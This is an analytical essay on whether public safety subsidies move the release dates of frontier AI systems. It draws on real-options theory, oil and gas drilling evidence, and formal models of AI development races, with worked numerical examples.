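# Do safety subsidies change when frontier AI systems are released?

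## What counts as a safety subsidy and as a change in the release date

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each largely decides when to let outsiders use them. Governments have begun to pay for work to make these systems safer by funding research and supplying computing power. They could also cut a developer's taxes or limit the damages it might owe after an accident. Safety work takes time as well as money, so any of this help might change when a system reaches the public, or it might only improve the developer's finances.

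No published study appears to measure how a subsidy affects an AI system's release date. The evidence consists of formal models of AI races, a short record of delayed AI systems, and experience from other industries such as energy and medicines. The models show only what follows from their assumptions, and cases from other industries can show only that a similar payment once changed a similar decision, not how an AI developer would respond to one.

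### Frontier systems and public help

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar definition from the UK government, under which a frontier system performs a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced systems. If a developer holds a system back for a year, it may no longer be at the frontier when it is released, so a delay changes the release's value as well as its date. The same paper uses "frontier AI developers" only for organisations that design and train complete systems, which excludes firms that build products on top of them. A grant to one of those firms would go to a company that has no influence over when the underlying system is released.

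A safety subsidy is public help that aims to make AI safer, in the form of money, tax relief, computing power or relief from legal liability. Cheap computing power for AI developers in general does not count, even if some of it is used for safety research. Free expertise is a borderline case. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister offers AI companies the help of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, including independent evaluation of their models. Neither side pays the other, but a developer that accepts gets testing it would otherwise have to buy or do without.

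### Five dates

"The release date" can refer to several different events in the life of one system:

- End of training: the developer stops adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and has a version it could ship.
- Internal deployment: the developer's own staff start using the system, for instance to write code or do AI research.
- Limited access: chosen outsiders, such as testers or selected customers, can use it.
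- General availability: any customer who accepts the terms can use it.
- Publication of the weights: anybody can download the model and run a copy, which the developer can't take back.

Here, a system is released when people outside the developer first get access to it. That access is usually limited, and a few outside testers are enough to count, so a release date is hard to interpret without knowing the kind of release. Many systems never reach full release. Developers can also deploy a system internally long before releasing it, and some of the risk begins then.

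US legislators have started to treat internal deployment separately from public release. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describe two bills from the summer of 2026 in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written with colleagues. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish how they review risk assessments before they deploy a model internally, and to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would extend reporting to models that never leave the company, including those that have shown they can materially speed up or automate AI research.

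A subsidy can move one of these dates without moving the others. If a government pays specialists to test a new model, the developer might open limited access a month sooner because the testers are ready, but keep the same date for general availability. A payment to withhold the weights for a year would delay only their release. A grant for tools that monitor AI agents inside the company could bring internal deployment forward without customers noticing.

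The effect on the release date also depends on where the safety work gets its computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. If safety research takes its share from capability research, the next system would probably finish training later. If it takes its share from customers, the training schedule can stay the same, but customers get less service. Extra computing power from a government could make it unnecessary to take from either, and the subsidy would then prevent a delay that the safety work would otherwise have caused.

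### Earlier or later than what?

An effect on timing is a comparison with the date that would have occurred without the subsidy. Write $T_1$ for the release date with the subsidy and $T_0$ for the date without it. The effect is

$$\Delta = T_1 - T_0,$$

which is negative if the subsidy brings the release forward and positive if it pushes the release back. Only $T_1$ ever happens. Anyone who wants to know $\Delta$ has to estimate $T_0$, and the developer's announced date is a poor stand-in, because developers miss announced dates for all sorts of reasons.

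In a hypothetical case, a developer announces general availability for 1 March, receives a safety grant in January and launches on 1 June. The grant caused the three-month delay only if the developer would otherwise have launched on 1 March. If the developer's own tests had found a fault that would have delayed the launch until 1 July without the grant, then the grant brought the launch forward by a month. If the fault would have delayed the launch until 1 June, the grant had no effect on the date.

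Rivals further complicate $T_0$. In the formal model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper inputs for one developer directly affect how it divides its investment between performance and safety, and indirectly affect that division by changing its competition with the other developer. The comparison therefore also has to include what rivals would have done, because a subsidy to one company could change only a rival's release date.

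Four outcomes are worth telling apart. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Outcome, compared with no subsidy | AI example |
|---|---|
| Earlier | A grant pays for extra testers, who clear a model for general availability a month sooner. |
| Later | A payment for waiting persuades a developer to keep a finished model in limited access for three more months. |
| Same date but safer | Free computing power buys a second round of attack tests within a fixed launch schedule. |
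| Same date and a windfall payment | A tax credit refunds part of a testing budget that the developer had already approved. |

A windfall payment is a subsidy for work the firm would have done anyway, at the same time. Outsiders can't easily distinguish it from the third outcome, because in both cases the launch happens on schedule and the developer can point to safety work that received public money. Telling them apart requires estimating whether the work would have happened without the subsidy, as well as when the release would have happened.

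The table also doesn't settle whether an earlier or later release is safer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal model of open-weight release, shows why for the last of the five dates. When a developer withholds its weights, other people look for substitutes, and some find them faster than others. In the model, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at rate $\lambda_S$ and defenders at rate $\lambda_D$. If waiting times are exponential, a member of a group with rate $\lambda$ has probability $e^{-\lambda t}$ of still lacking a substitute after time $t$. With made-up rates of 0.2 a month for attackers and 0.05 for defenders, about 30 percent of the attackers and 74 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute after six months, so withholding would have mostly delayed the defenders.

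That result concerns who gains access, and the paper does not present it as a case for immediate publication, because the overall ranking also depends on misuse by less capable people and on irreversible losses. Giving selected defenders access first can create a head start, provided they use the system before attackers find a substitute. A subsidy that funded this early access would bring limited access forward and might delay publication, so a single figure for "the delay" would omit most of its effect.

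### The instruments

Research grants are the most established form of help. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to the institute's page *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund started in July 2025 with about £15 million, and the institute added £12 million when it published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. In the same announcement, the institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the Project has since closed applications, and its website says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. In October 2026 HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, announced a further £120 million for the institute itself. *Chancellor unveils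 Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) says this money is for testing, research and technical standards, and does not mention the Alignment Project.

Only part of the £27 million is strictly a safety subsidy, because companies and philanthropies contribute alongside governments. Very little of it could reach a frontier developer's budget. Some of the funders accept for-profit applicants, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) warns that an enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in public grants of this kind over three fiscal years. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating expenses for the previous year above $12 billion. At the exchange rate Reuters gives, the whole £27 million would cover a little more than one day of those expenses. If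 the Alignment Project changes a release date, it will probably do so through its research, which could produce a quicker safety test that brings a launch forward or reveal a flaw that delays one.

The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out monthly grant payments in arrears, based on reports on research milestones. None of the grant conditions mentions the release of an AI system.

General tax relief for research and development (R&D) can reach a developer directly. The US research credit, under Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, rewards many kinds of research spending, including qualifying safety research. Section 41 sets no release date, but it excludes research on a product after its commercial production begins, which gives a firm a mild reason to do its safety work before launch. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) describes a proposed safety credit modeled on the research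 credit.

Subsidised computing power often comes with a grant. The Alignment Project started with £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). AWS is a private company, so this is public help mainly because a public body organises it. The credits let researchers run experiments beyond the usual academic budget, and the application terms again set no release date.

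Prizes pay for results, and purchase commitments promise developers a customer. The British budget of autumn 2026 contained both, though neither is specifically about safety. Reuters lists a £15 million prize for AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare, and £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade body, techUK, lists £80 million for R&D procurement. HM Treasury's £25 million challenge fund for AI and cyber security firms comes closer to a safety subsidy, but it supports defences against attack and doesn't depend on when frontier developers release their systems. None of the three announcements ties this money to a release date. Arbel would go further and give customers a tax credit for using systems with a safety certificate, for example 10 percent per token (the unit of text by which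 developers charge). That proposal doesn't specify a release date either, but a developer might well delay general availability until it had the certificate.

Limits on liability cost the government nothing when it grants them. A liability cap is a legal upper limit on the damages a firm must pay, and a safe harbour is legal protection for a firm that meets stated conditions. An example from outside AI is the US Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for accidents at nuclear reactors licensed before a cut-off date. A cap leaves timing to the firm unless it has a cut-off date like this one, which gives applicants some reason to hurry.

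### What supporters hope for

Calling a subsidy "safety-motivated" describes its aim and leaves its effect open. It doesn't even settle which effect on timing the supporters would welcome.

Some people who worry about AI risk want powerful systems to arrive later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may create in a month, for example at 1 percent, with outside assessors judging the risk. The cap applies to the hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. A 1 percent cap is high, since a company that stayed at it for a year would run a cumulative risk of about 11 percent. For somebody who wants to slow development until the risk falls, a subsidy that brought releases forward could be a failure even if it made each system somewhat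 safer. Waiting also carries risk on this view, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes earlier work that weighs the safety gained by waiting against the hazard during the wait. In the paper's own model, the hazard falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so what a developer does with the extra months matters a good deal.

Others want safe systems sooner. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, the British government argued in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that progress on alignment builds trust and so supports adoption. Arbel recommends tax credits and procurement incentives partly because they don't "slow development". That claim appeals to a deregulatory Washington, but he offers no measurements to support it. He concedes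 that genuine safety investment is hard to separate from general capability work, but argues that developers already have every incentive to invest in capabilities and would gain little by diverting a modest subsidy. This argument deals with deliberate abuse better than with cases where the same research makes a system safer, more capable and ready to release sooner.

If automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, Fist and Khan would use incentives to draw companies away from the riskiest research and towards work that makes further automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. Such a policy could achieve its aims by delaying the next system's internal deployment while bringing forward the current system's general availability.

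## Why a developer without rivals may gain by waiting

Whether a subsidy changes a release date depends on when the developer would have released without it, which is easiest to work out when there are no rivals. Suppose a developer has finished training a system, has no competitor close behind, and can release it now or later. It may do better by waiting. The option value of waiting is what a firm gains by putting off a costly or irreversible decision until it knows more. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is costly to reverse, and the firm learns something useful while it waits. Otherwise, waiting only delays the income.

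A firm that could invest either now or next year gives up the option to wait when it invests now. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, counts this loss as part of the cost of investing. Business schools usually teach firms to invest whenever a project's expected income, discounted to today's value, at least covers its cost, a rule that omits the loss because it treats the choice as now or never. In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10 percent discount rate, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm misses a year of sales.

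### A release that might be flawed

A developer deciding on a release faces a similar choice, except that it has to test the system to learn anything. In a hypothetical case, a release earns the developer 100 if the system is sound, which has a probability of 0.7, and loses it 120 if the system is flawed. The discount rate is again 10 percent. Releasing now is worth

$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 120 = 34.$$

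A year of testing would show whether the system is sound, and the developer would then release only a sound one. Testing first is worth

$$\frac{0.7 \times 100}{1.1} \approx 63.6.$$

Waiting costs the developer about 6.4, because an expected gain of 70 arrives a year late, but it avoids an expected loss of 36. The option value of waiting is the difference, 29.6. Testing is free in this example, so 29.6 is also the most the developer would pay for it today.

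Releasing now has a positive value, so a developer that had to choose between now and never would release. If it could test first, it would need to be much more confident that the system is sound to release now. Immediate release is profitable once the probability $p$ that the system is sound exceeds about 0.55, but testing first is better until $p$ reaches about 0.93. Between those two figures, a developer following the business-school rule releases a year too early.

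The developer's choice depends far more on the size of the loss from a flawed release than on the discount rate. With the other numbers unchanged, the discount rate would have to exceed 106 percent a year for immediate release to be the better choice. If the loss were about 21 instead of 120, the developer would be indifferent between releasing immediately and testing first.

The example also assumes that the developer abandons a flawed system. If the developer could repair half of the flawed systems during the year of testing, the probability of having a sound system to release would be 0.85, and waiting would be worth 77.3.

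### The investment threshold

Testing removes all the uncertainty in this example after a year. Many firms face uncertainty that never goes away, because the value of their project keeps changing. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when such a firm should invest, and economists now often cite the result from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook. In the version with a fixed cost, which Pindyck derives in his earlier paper, the project's value $V$ follows a random path:

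$$dV = \alpha V\,dt + \sigma V\,dz.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the expected growth rate of the value, $\sigma$ is its volatility (roughly, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes), and $dz$ is a random shock. At any time the firm can pay a cost $I$, which it can't recover, and receive the project. It should do so the first time $V$ reaches the threshold

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\,I, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}.$$

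The risk-free interest rate is $r$. The return that investors require from the project, minus $\alpha$, is $\delta$. It measures what the firm gives up by waiting, such as the income a finished project would already be earning. $\beta$ is calculated from the other three. It is greater than 1 whenever $\delta$ is positive, which makes the threshold higher than $I$.

The formula follows from two conditions at the threshold. While the firm waits, its option to invest is worth $AV^\beta$, where $A$ is a constant. At the threshold, the option must be worth what the firm gets by investing, so $A(V^*)^\beta = V^* - I$. The two values must also change at the same rate, or the firm could do better with a slightly different threshold, so $\beta A (V^*)^{\beta-1} = 1$. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $V^*/\beta = V^* - I$, which rearranges to the formula.

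The table shows the threshold for an interest rate of 4 percent, which Pindyck also uses.

| Volatility $\sigma$ | Cost of waiting $\delta$ | $\beta$ | Threshold as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 |

The second row matches McDonald and Siegel's finding, from simulations with reasonable parameter values, that a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

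More uncertainty raises the threshold because a firm that waits can invest if the value rises and decline if it falls. Larger swings therefore increase its possible gain but not its possible loss, while a firm that has already invested is exposed to swings in both directions. Pindyck points out that this result doesn't require firms to dislike risk. A higher $\delta$ lowers the threshold because the firm gives up more with each month it waits, and competition can raise $\delta$ by taking business from a firm that waits.

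For an AI release, $V$ would be what the release is worth to the developer now. $I$ would include only what the developer commits by releasing, such as launch costs, promises to customers and any irreparable damage to its reputation. Money already spent on training doesn't belong in $I$, because it is gone whatever the developer decides.

For AI, though, the formula is mainly useful for finding the direction of each effect, and it should not be expected to give a launch date. The standard derivation relies on traded assets whose prices move with the value of the project, and Pindyck notes that there may be none for a new product unrelated to existing ones. The firm can then still solve the problem with a discount rate of its own, but there is no theory for choosing the correct rate without strong assumptions about its investors or managers. The model also assumes that the firm can watch the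 project's value as it changes, whereas a flaw in a trained system is there from the start and the developer has to find it.

### Can the developer take a release back?

Whether a developer can reverse a release depends heavily on how it releases the system. It can't take back published weights, but it can withdraw access to a system that runs on its own servers.

Suppose the developer in the example could withdraw a flawed system quickly enough to keep its loss to 20. Releasing now would then be worth 64, slightly more than the 63.6 from testing first, so the developer would have no reason to wait. If it published the weights instead, the loss would stay at 120 and the year of testing would still be worthwhile. The developer could therefore reasonably offer access through its servers immediately and wait a year before publishing the weights.

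However, withdrawing access doesn't undo harm that has already happened. If somebody has used the system to break into a hospital's network, switching the system off won't help the hospital. Customers also lose the products they have built on the system, which gives the developer a commercial reason not to withdraw it. Access through servers is easy to reverse only if the developer notices the flaw early and little has gone wrong by then.

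Some product changes are also easier to reverse than others. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) tries to explain why AI developers tend to go long periods without a release, then issue a burst of small updates, and only occasionally introduce a new base model. His model has a single developer whose technical and reputational standing rises and falls at random. The developer can make a cheap, reversible change (a "patch") or a more expensive and less reversible one (a "pivot"). Its best policy is to patch when its standing falls to a lower threshold, pivot when it rises to an upper one, and do nothing in between. As in Pindyck's model, the developer waits because each change has a fixed cost and its standing may yet move.

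Buhai assumes that the developer knows its own standing while buyers see only occasional, noisy results on performance and safety. The developer controls how often those results appear, and buyers adopt the product once they think well enough of it. One of his predictions is that developers publish fewer results just before a major change. He proposes to check this against release notes and evaluation reports.

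His notion of reversibility is narrower than the one that matters for dangerous systems. He models it as the cost of undoing a change after an indebted firm is taken over, and shows that debt can reduce the firm's total value by no more than that cost. The developer's payoff depends on its standing and on what buyers believe, and doesn't separately include harm to outsiders. The model gives a reason a developer might release small fixes immediately and hesitate over a new base model, but it doesn't show that the hesitation makes anyone safer.

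### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The argument so far assumes that a year of testing reveals every flaw. But some flaws appear only when many people use a system for purposes the developer didn't think of, and no amount of laboratory testing would reveal those.

Suppose that testing catches a share $d$ of flawed systems and never rejects a sound one. The developer releases whatever passes, so testing first is worth

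$$\frac{70 - 36(1-d)}{1.1}.$$

If testing catches half of the flawed systems, waiting is worth 47.3, which still beats releasing now. If it catches none, waiting is worth 30.9 and the delay gains nothing. Waiting breaks even when testing catches only about 9 percent of flawed systems, because in this example a flaw causes a much larger loss than a year's delay. If a system lost half of its value in a year, perhaps because the developer's own next model replaced it, testing would have to catch a much larger share to justify waiting.

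*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both ways of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society. It learns by doing, since a larger scale reveals more about the technology, and by waiting, since some information arrives with time at any given scale. Learning by doing may spread a dangerous technology that the firm can't pull back, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits of a good one. The two can also depend on each other. For example, a side effect might show up only after many people have used a technology for several years, so neither a short, large trial nor a long, small one would reveal it.

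The firm in this model may wait even when scaling up further looks profitable today. Waiting lets it stay at its current scale if bad news arrives later. If the news is good, the firm has lost some income by waiting.

Suppose instead that only use reveals the flaw. The developer gives access to a tenth of its customers now and to the rest after a year if nothing goes wrong. The first stage is worth a tenth of 34, or 3.4. The second is worth 0.7 × 90 / 1.1, or about 57.3, for a total of 60.7. That is nearly as good as the perfect laboratory test and far better than releasing to everyone now or waiting without learning. The calculation assumes that a tenth of users is enough to expose the flaw. It also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which would be false if the flaw let one malicious user cause most of the damage.

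*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for companies that buy AI systems rather than develop them. Its author works for a venture investor, Omega Venture Partners. In the model, a company can deploy a system fully, run a pilot or wait. Greater uncertainty about future AI systems makes waiting and piloting more valuable but doesn't change the value of deploying now, because a company that has deployed takes the bad outcomes along with the good ones. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs. Limited access plays a similar role for a developer, and the same condition would apply. Giving a few testers access is worthwhile if the developer learns something from them that it can use before general availability.

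Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the scale of a technology can never go down. This assumption fits published weights well, but it fits a system on the developer's own servers less well. There the developer can reduce access again, so staying small has less option value. They also consider a version in which a bad technology can become good as people find remedies, perhaps more slowly when the technology is widespread. Waiting then allows time for repairs as well as providing information, much as the developer in the example used a year to fix half of its flawed systems.

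### Do firms really wait?

Firms may not time their investments as the theory recommends. Some of the clearest evidence on whether they do comes from oil drilling in Texas, where the decision to drill is hard to reverse and the uncertainty has a market price. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, examined whether companies drilled fewer wells when they had reason to expect larger swings in the oil price.

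Kellogg measured the expected volatility of oil prices using the prices of options on oil futures, which depend on how much traders think the oil price will move. He then built a model in which a company decides each month whether to drill a well or wait. For a given oil price, rig rental cost and expected volatility, the model gives the lowest well productivity at which drilling is better than waiting. Higher volatility raises that minimum. His sample has 1,150 wells, with an average drilling cost of about $387,000, and covers 1993 to 2003, a useful period because volatility rose substantially after 1999.

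Companies cut back their drilling by about as much as the theory recommends. Ignoring changes in volatility would have cost them an economically significant amount. The volatility measure based on options explained their decisions better than measures based on past prices, which suggests the companies were looking ahead. The estimates are less certain than they first appear, because the standard errors roughly tripled in some versions of the model when Kellogg allowed for errors in his estimate of how companies expected prices to move.

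Like a developer without rivals, the companies Kellogg studied had no neighbours to influence their decisions, because the study covered only fields run by a single company. *Real Option Exercise* (Décaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2019) studied natural gas in Oklahoma, where companies do have neighbours. It followed 2,853 drilling units on which a company already had one producing well and could add more at any time. Price and volatility again affected the timing. But a company was 10.9 to 38.2 percent more likely to drill when drilling on adjacent units was one standard deviation higher, which made neighbours' drilling about as important as price or volatility.

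Companies apparently learned from their neighbours' wells. The effect was strongest when the neighbours had the most experience. The three authors consider a race for the same gas unlikely, because gas in shale hardly moves between units. Adding the information from neighbours to the standard model brought its predicted drilling dates closer to the actual ones. A developer without rivals has no rival releases to learn from, so more of its information has to come from its own tests and users.

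Both studies support the general claim that firms delay costly, irreversible decisions when uncertainty gives them a reason to, but they provide much less evidence about how long an AI developer would wait. Unlike oil in the ground, an AI system becomes outdated while its developer waits. Drilling companies can also estimate volatility from market prices, but no such market exists for hidden flaws in an unreleased model. Most importantly, a company that drills too early mainly loses its own money, while a developer that releases an AI system too early could also harm others.

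### When other people bear part of the harm

The 120 in the example is the developer's own loss. Suppose that a flawed release also costs other people 80, which the developer doesn't have to pay. For society, releasing now is worth 70 − 0.3 × 200, or 10, while testing first is still worth 63.6. Waiting is therefore worth 53.6 to society and 29.6 to the developer. The difference of 24 is the expected harm to other people that testing would prevent.

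In this case the developer tests anyway, so the difference doesn't affect the release date, but it could if testing cost money. If the year of testing cost 40, testing first would be worth only 23.6, and the developer would release immediately because it could expect 34. Society would still be better off with the test, expecting 23.6 rather than 10. A safety subsidy might close this kind of gap.

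Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a more general version of this result. They describe the firm's payoff as a function $g$ of society's payoff and assume that $g$ is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as society's payoff rises. In the simplest case, the firm's share of the gains is at least as large as its share of the losses. The example fits, because the developer receives all of the gains and bears 60 percent of the losses. If $\Delta_F$ is what the firm expects to gain by keeping the technology at a smaller scale, and $\Delta_S$ is what society expects to gain, then

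$$\Delta_S \ge \frac{\Delta_F}{g'(0)},$$

where $g'(0)$ is the slope of $g$ just above zero. When the firm wants to go slowly, society therefore benefits too. When the firm wants to go fast, society may or may not. This is why the two authors favour a cap on how quickly a firm can scale up, which a regulator adjusts as information arrives. The firm remains free to go more slowly than the cap allows.

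The assumption about shares could fail for a frontier AI system. Customers may gain far more from a useful system than they pay for it, and they lose those gains during a delay. Suppose that a sound release would bring other people benefits worth 1,000, on top of the 100 that the developer earns. Releasing now would then be worth 710 to society, even after counting the extra 80 of harm from a flawed system, while testing first would be worth 700. An immediate release would be better for society, but the developer would still wait because it bears so little of the loss from the delay.

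## How competition shortens the wait

Now suppose that the developer in the example has a rival with a similar system. Releasing now is still worth 34, and testing for a year first would still be worth 63.6 if nobody else released in the meantime. But if the rival does release and takes half of the developer's market, a sound system will earn 50 instead of 100, and testing first is worth only

$$\frac{0.7 \times 50}{1.1} \approx 31.8.$$

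The developer therefore releases the system untested, even though it is no safer than before. It would do the same whenever waiting a year would lose it more than about 47 percent of its market.

Suppose the rival is an identical developer facing the same choice, and any customers one developer loses by waiting go to the other. A developer that releases alone then earns 150 from a sound system, so releasing is worth 0.7 × 150 − 36, or 69. The table shows a developer's expected payoff in each case.

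| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases now | 34 | 69 |
| Developer tests first | 31.8 | 63.6 |

Releasing now is the better choice for each developer whatever the rival does, so both release untested and expect 34, though each would expect 63.6 if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A rival also changes what a subsidy can do. A developer without rivals would test anyway, so a government payment for testing would be a windfall. With a rival, a payment of 6 to each developer that tests before release would make testing the better choice for both, and their releases would come a year later. Helping with the cost of testing would make no difference, because testing is already free in the example and the developers skip it only to keep their customers.

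### Pre-emption

The example allows only two release dates, now and a year from now. When firms can choose any date, competition can bring a release forward in many small steps. Pre-emption means releasing earlier than a firm would otherwise like, to get ahead of a rival. Economists usually trace the argument to a 1985 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole about firms adopting a new technology.

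Suppose that two firms would each like to release on 1 December, when their products will be ready, but the firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. The extra market share or profit from releasing first is called the first-mover advantage. To get it, one firm can release on 30 November with a product that is hardly any worse. The other can foresee this and plan for 29 November, and so on. The dates stop moving only when the product would be so unfinished that a firm does just as well by letting its rival go first and releasing a better product later to a smaller market. At that point, the leader and the follower expect the same profit, because the harm from releasing an unfinished product cancels out the first-mover advantage.

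### A model of release dates

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this argument to frontier AI. The paper is a preprint without peer review, which its author marks "preliminary and incomplete", but it is unusual in modelling the release date itself. Two firms start developing at the same time, and firm $i$ chooses its release time $t_i$ to maximise

$$\pi_i = e^{-rt_i}\, v(q(t_i))\, s_i.$$

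The first factor discounts later income at rate $r$. The second is the value to customers of a system of quality $q$, which improves with development time, but more and more slowly. The third is the firm's market share, which is $\alpha$ if it releases first, $1-\alpha$ if it releases second, and one half if both firms release together.

In Qi's numerical example, quality is $1-e^{-t}$, customers value a system at its quality, the discount rate is 0.1 and the first firm gets 70 percent of the market. Time has no calendar unit. A firm with no rival releases at 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91 and is improving too slowly to justify more delay. With a rival, the first release comes at the time $t$ that solves

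$$0.7\, e^{-0.1t}(1-e^{-t}) = 0.3 \times 0.715,$$

where 0.715 is the discounted value of the whole market to a firm that releases at 2.40. The solution is 0.38, when quality is only 0.32.

Qi also works out the best date for society by adding a harm to outsiders that shrinks as quality improves. That date is 2.64, so rivalry accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap between it and the race's date, and harm that even a firm without rivals would ignore accounts for the rest. Giving the harm ten times as much weight would move society's date only to about 3.3.

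The first-mover share matters a great deal. The table applies the same equation to other values.

| Share of the first firm | First release | Quality at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 51% | 1.67 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Even a 51 percent share brings the first release forward by almost a third. Near 2.40, a firm loses very little by releasing slightly early, so a small advantage is enough to make firms race to release first.

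The paper is inconsistent about when the second firm releases. In its main proposition, both firms release at 0.38, but in the equation behind that number, the second firm waits until 2.40. The equation makes more sense, because a firm that let its rival go first and waited until 2.40 would earn 0.21, while if both released at 0.38, they would split the market and earn about 0.15 each. Each would earn 0.36 if they could agree to both wait until 2.40.

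The inconsistency weakens Qi's evidence from actual releases. Qi points out that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models between 12 and 24 November 2025, and treats this as confirmation that rivals release almost simultaneously. But the equation predicts that one developer will hurry and the other will wait, not that they will release together. Developers might also release close together for other reasons, such as getting the same new chips at about the same time.

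A larger problem is that market shares in the model depend only on the order of release. A firm that releases first with a system of quality 0.32 keeps 70 percent of the market even after its rival offers one of quality 0.91. Some customers are locked in, for instance because they have built products on one developer's system, but many could switch to a system almost three times as good. If they did, the first firm would have much less reason to hurry. The model gives a clear reason for early release, but it probably exaggerates how early firms would release.

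Competition can also shorten the period of limited access. In an extension that Qi only sketches, a larger first-mover advantage makes it more expensive for a developer to keep most customers out, so the developer moves to general availability sooner.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry?

The firms in Qi's model ignore any harm their systems might do, but a developer would presumably care about a disaster that destroyed its own business. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers that care about such a disaster and asks how much of their speed comes from competition.

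In the model, three AI companies start with systems that can automate machine learning engineering and try to build systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. A company that chooses a larger share finishes sooner but has less time to learn about safety. A disaster at any company destroys all three. The model covers when development ends, and a company could still hold the finished system back from customers.

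Company $n$ maximises

$$U_n = e^{-\bar{H}}\, e^{-rT_n}\,(\Pi p_n + B).$$

The first factor is the probability that no disaster happens, where $\bar{H}$ is the total hazard from all three companies over the whole period. $T_n$ is the company's arrival date. If the company survives, it has a business worth $B$ and a chance $p_n$ of winning a commercial prize $\Pi$. $p_n$ depends on how early the company arrives compared with the others.

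Gan then calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. The answer is 8.3 percent, meaning a reduction of 0.083, and it has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 percent, because a month's delay postpones the company's income.
- Uncounted hazard adds 0.50 percent. When one company slows down, all three become safer, but it counts only its own third of the benefit. The total benefit therefore has to be three times as large.
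- The contest for the prize adds 7.5 percent. A month's delay costs the company 2.5 percent of its expected payoff through worse odds of winning, and this also triples because it counts only a third of the safety benefit.

If a single rule set the same research share for all three companies, none could get ahead of the others, and the share would reflect the whole hazard. Discounting would then be the only remaining reason to shorten the wait. The table shows what happens in Gan's scenario.

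| | Share of computing power for research | Months to the end | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing without a contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These numbers rest on assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that the companies spend half of their computing power on research and that the prize makes up half of the industry's value. Gan then sets the importance of arriving early at the level that makes that research share the companies' best choice. This gives a company one year ahead of two tied rivals a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. The 7.5 percent is therefore the value needed to explain the assumed speed, given the rest of the model. If the probability of disaster at full speed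 is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the total falls from 8.3 percent to 1.7 percent, and the contest's part falls to about 1 percent.

The share of the gap between racing and a common rule that is attributed to the contest also depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of disaster falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If Gan first makes each company count the full hazard from its own research, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a company that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight to the prize. With a 25 percent probability of disaster, the corresponding shares are 69, 20 and 44 percent. The contest is therefore a major cause of the hurry in all these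 calculations, but whether it is the main cause depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet.

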